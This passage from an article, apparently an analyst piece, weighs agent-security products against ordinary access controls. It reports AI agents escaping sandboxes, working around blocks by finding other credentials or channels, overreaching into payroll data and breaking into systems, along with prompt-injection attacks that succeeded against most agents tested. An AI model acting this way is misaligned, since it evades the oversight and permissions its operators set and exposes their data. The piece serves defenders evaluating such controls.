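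Mint's finding is still plausible, because OpenAI's agents had a new message board within days of losing the shared credential behind their old one. But models differ so much that an average for all agents means little, and a buyer would need to know the rate for the models its own agents use. On Anthropic's programming tasks, for example, Mythos 5 often tried to get out of its sandbox and Mythos 5.1 never did.

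If Mint's figures are roughly right, a product that wrongly blocked 1,000 harmless requests a day would prompt several hundred attempts to get around it, and dozens might succeed. The figures would also suggest that many basic policies block one route to a piece of data and leave others open. Removing payroll access from the token closes every route that uses the token, although an agent might still find another credential.

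### No public test of the products

No independent test of Zenity's, AIR's or Mint's product appears to be public as of early December 2026. The directory Agent Security Index checks its listings against vendors' own websites, which can confirm that a vendor advertises a feature but not that it works. It marks products, including AIR's, as "Lab: pending".

Zenity announced that Gartner had called it "the company to beat" in governing agents, based on its design, customers' interest and its place in the market. The announcement carries the standard notice that Gartner endorses no vendor. Zenity also says its revenue has tripled in each of the past two years, which shows that companies want the product, but few customers could measure how many bad actions it misses.

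Tests of agents are easier to find than tests of the products that guard them. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) reports an independent review of 100 agents in commercial use, in which only 11% withstood an attack from a single hostile document. Coding agents and agents that operate a computer were the most vulnerable. This supports the claim that companies need some protection, but it does not show that any particular product provides it. The review dates from June, and several of the newest models resist such attacks much better.

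The closest thing to an outside test of runtime control concerns Claude Code's auto mode. No attack succeeded in the test Anthropic commissioned, but an attack that Johann Rehberger designed specifically for auto mode usually succeeded. Mint's 99% figure could likewise be accurate for the threats Mint tried and still poorly predict what a determined attacker would achieve.

A fair test would use mostly harmless work and report both false alarms and missed attacks. It would let attackers adapt and include cases where an agent overreaches without an attacker involved. It should also compare the product with the cheaper alternative of running the same agents with tighter permissions and no product. Otherwise, a vendor could take credit for blocking payroll searches that a token with narrower permissions would have made impossible.

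In October 2026, Cisco published the code of Project Quarry, a rule language and engine for detecting attacks that unfold over several steps. Cisco says its commercial product uses the same engine, so outside researchers can look for gaps in at least part of that product.

A company could also run its own trial by setting a product to raise alerts without blocking anything for a few weeks, planting harmless test requests such as a search of dummy payroll records, and counting what the product finds and what it flags by mistake. It may also have to ask for the price, since in October Agent Security Index found no public pricing for 38 of the 62 products that were not purely open source.

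### Is ordinary security enough?

The day after Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos argued in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* that they did not change what defenders should do. He noted that Claude got in through weak passwords, reused credentials, an exposed debug page and services that required no login, without needing a previously unknown flaw. In his view, human intruders and agents use the same methods, so the same controls stop both.

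The later cases fit this argument well. WorkOS left an internal application on the internet with a guessable credential, and CERT-In called the weaknesses in India conventional. The argument also applies to a company's own agents. In *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, Cosgrove (2026) argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. The invoice agent inherited a senior accountant's access, and removing payroll access from its token would have prevented the search without software that infers intent.

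Another reason to doubt that the laboratory break-ins justify new products is that those cases may not apply broadly to businesses that don't test the hacking abilities of advanced models. The executives interviewed in *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026), an article in the trade publication CRN, accept this.

The same executives still think companies need to act. Kristin Lowery of the security firm Optiv calls rogue behaviour "a repeatable risk pattern", and says many organisations have no reliable inventory of their agents or of the data those agents can reach. Rocky Giglio, who runs Cloud Security Pros, says the answer is "good security practice", but adds that agents also require some new controls. Both sell security services, so they have a commercial interest in recommending action. Still, much of what the executives recommend, including inventories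 and logs, is ordinary security practice extended to a new kind of account.

Vendors have their strongest case when an agent needs sensitive access. Suppose the company expands the invoice agent's job to include staff expenses, which are stored in payroll, so its token must now give access to payroll. If searching for one repayment and searching through several hundred salaries use the same read permission, a permission check can't distinguish between them.

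A company accepts this risk with a senior accountant because it trusts the accountant's judgement. Dan Graves of WitnessAI told MSSP Alert that agents act at once with every permission they have, "without the judgment that constrains human behavior". Graves exaggerates, since some agents have refused to join attacks or stopped when they recognised a real company. But Anthropic's replays showed that this restraint can be unreliable, and an agent can read every salary before a human notices the first query. On this view, something has to examine each request in context, which passwords and firewalls don't do.

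McKerchar wants fixed controls wherever possible but accepts that model safeguards and instructions can add another layer of defence. He found it encouraging that Anthropic's newest model had stopped on its own. That reading was reasonable in July but looks less so since the replays. Some people on the vendors' side have doubts too. In an interview, Apelblat treated an agent's intent as only a starting point, partly because a user can give the agent a new request that nobody foresaw when setting it up.

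Ordinary security can address more of the expenses example than vendors imply. The company could give the agent access only to a view of the payroll database that shows expense repayments and hides salaries. It could also limit how many records the agent can read per hour. Neither measure requires software to infer why the agent is requesting the data. A gateway that enforces such rules is arguably ordinary security too, even if an agent security start-up sells it.

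On the evidence so far, companies should fix permissions, exposed systems and logging before they buy software that judges agents' behaviour. Those fixes would have prevented or limited more of the known incidents, and a company can check for itself that they work. The vendors' case for behaviour-judging software is much stronger for an assistant like Copilot, because its users want it to search everything they are allowed to see, and nobody can write a narrow database view for that in advance. A product that reliably recognised improper searches would be valuable there, but its vendor would need to publish how often it also flags proper ones.
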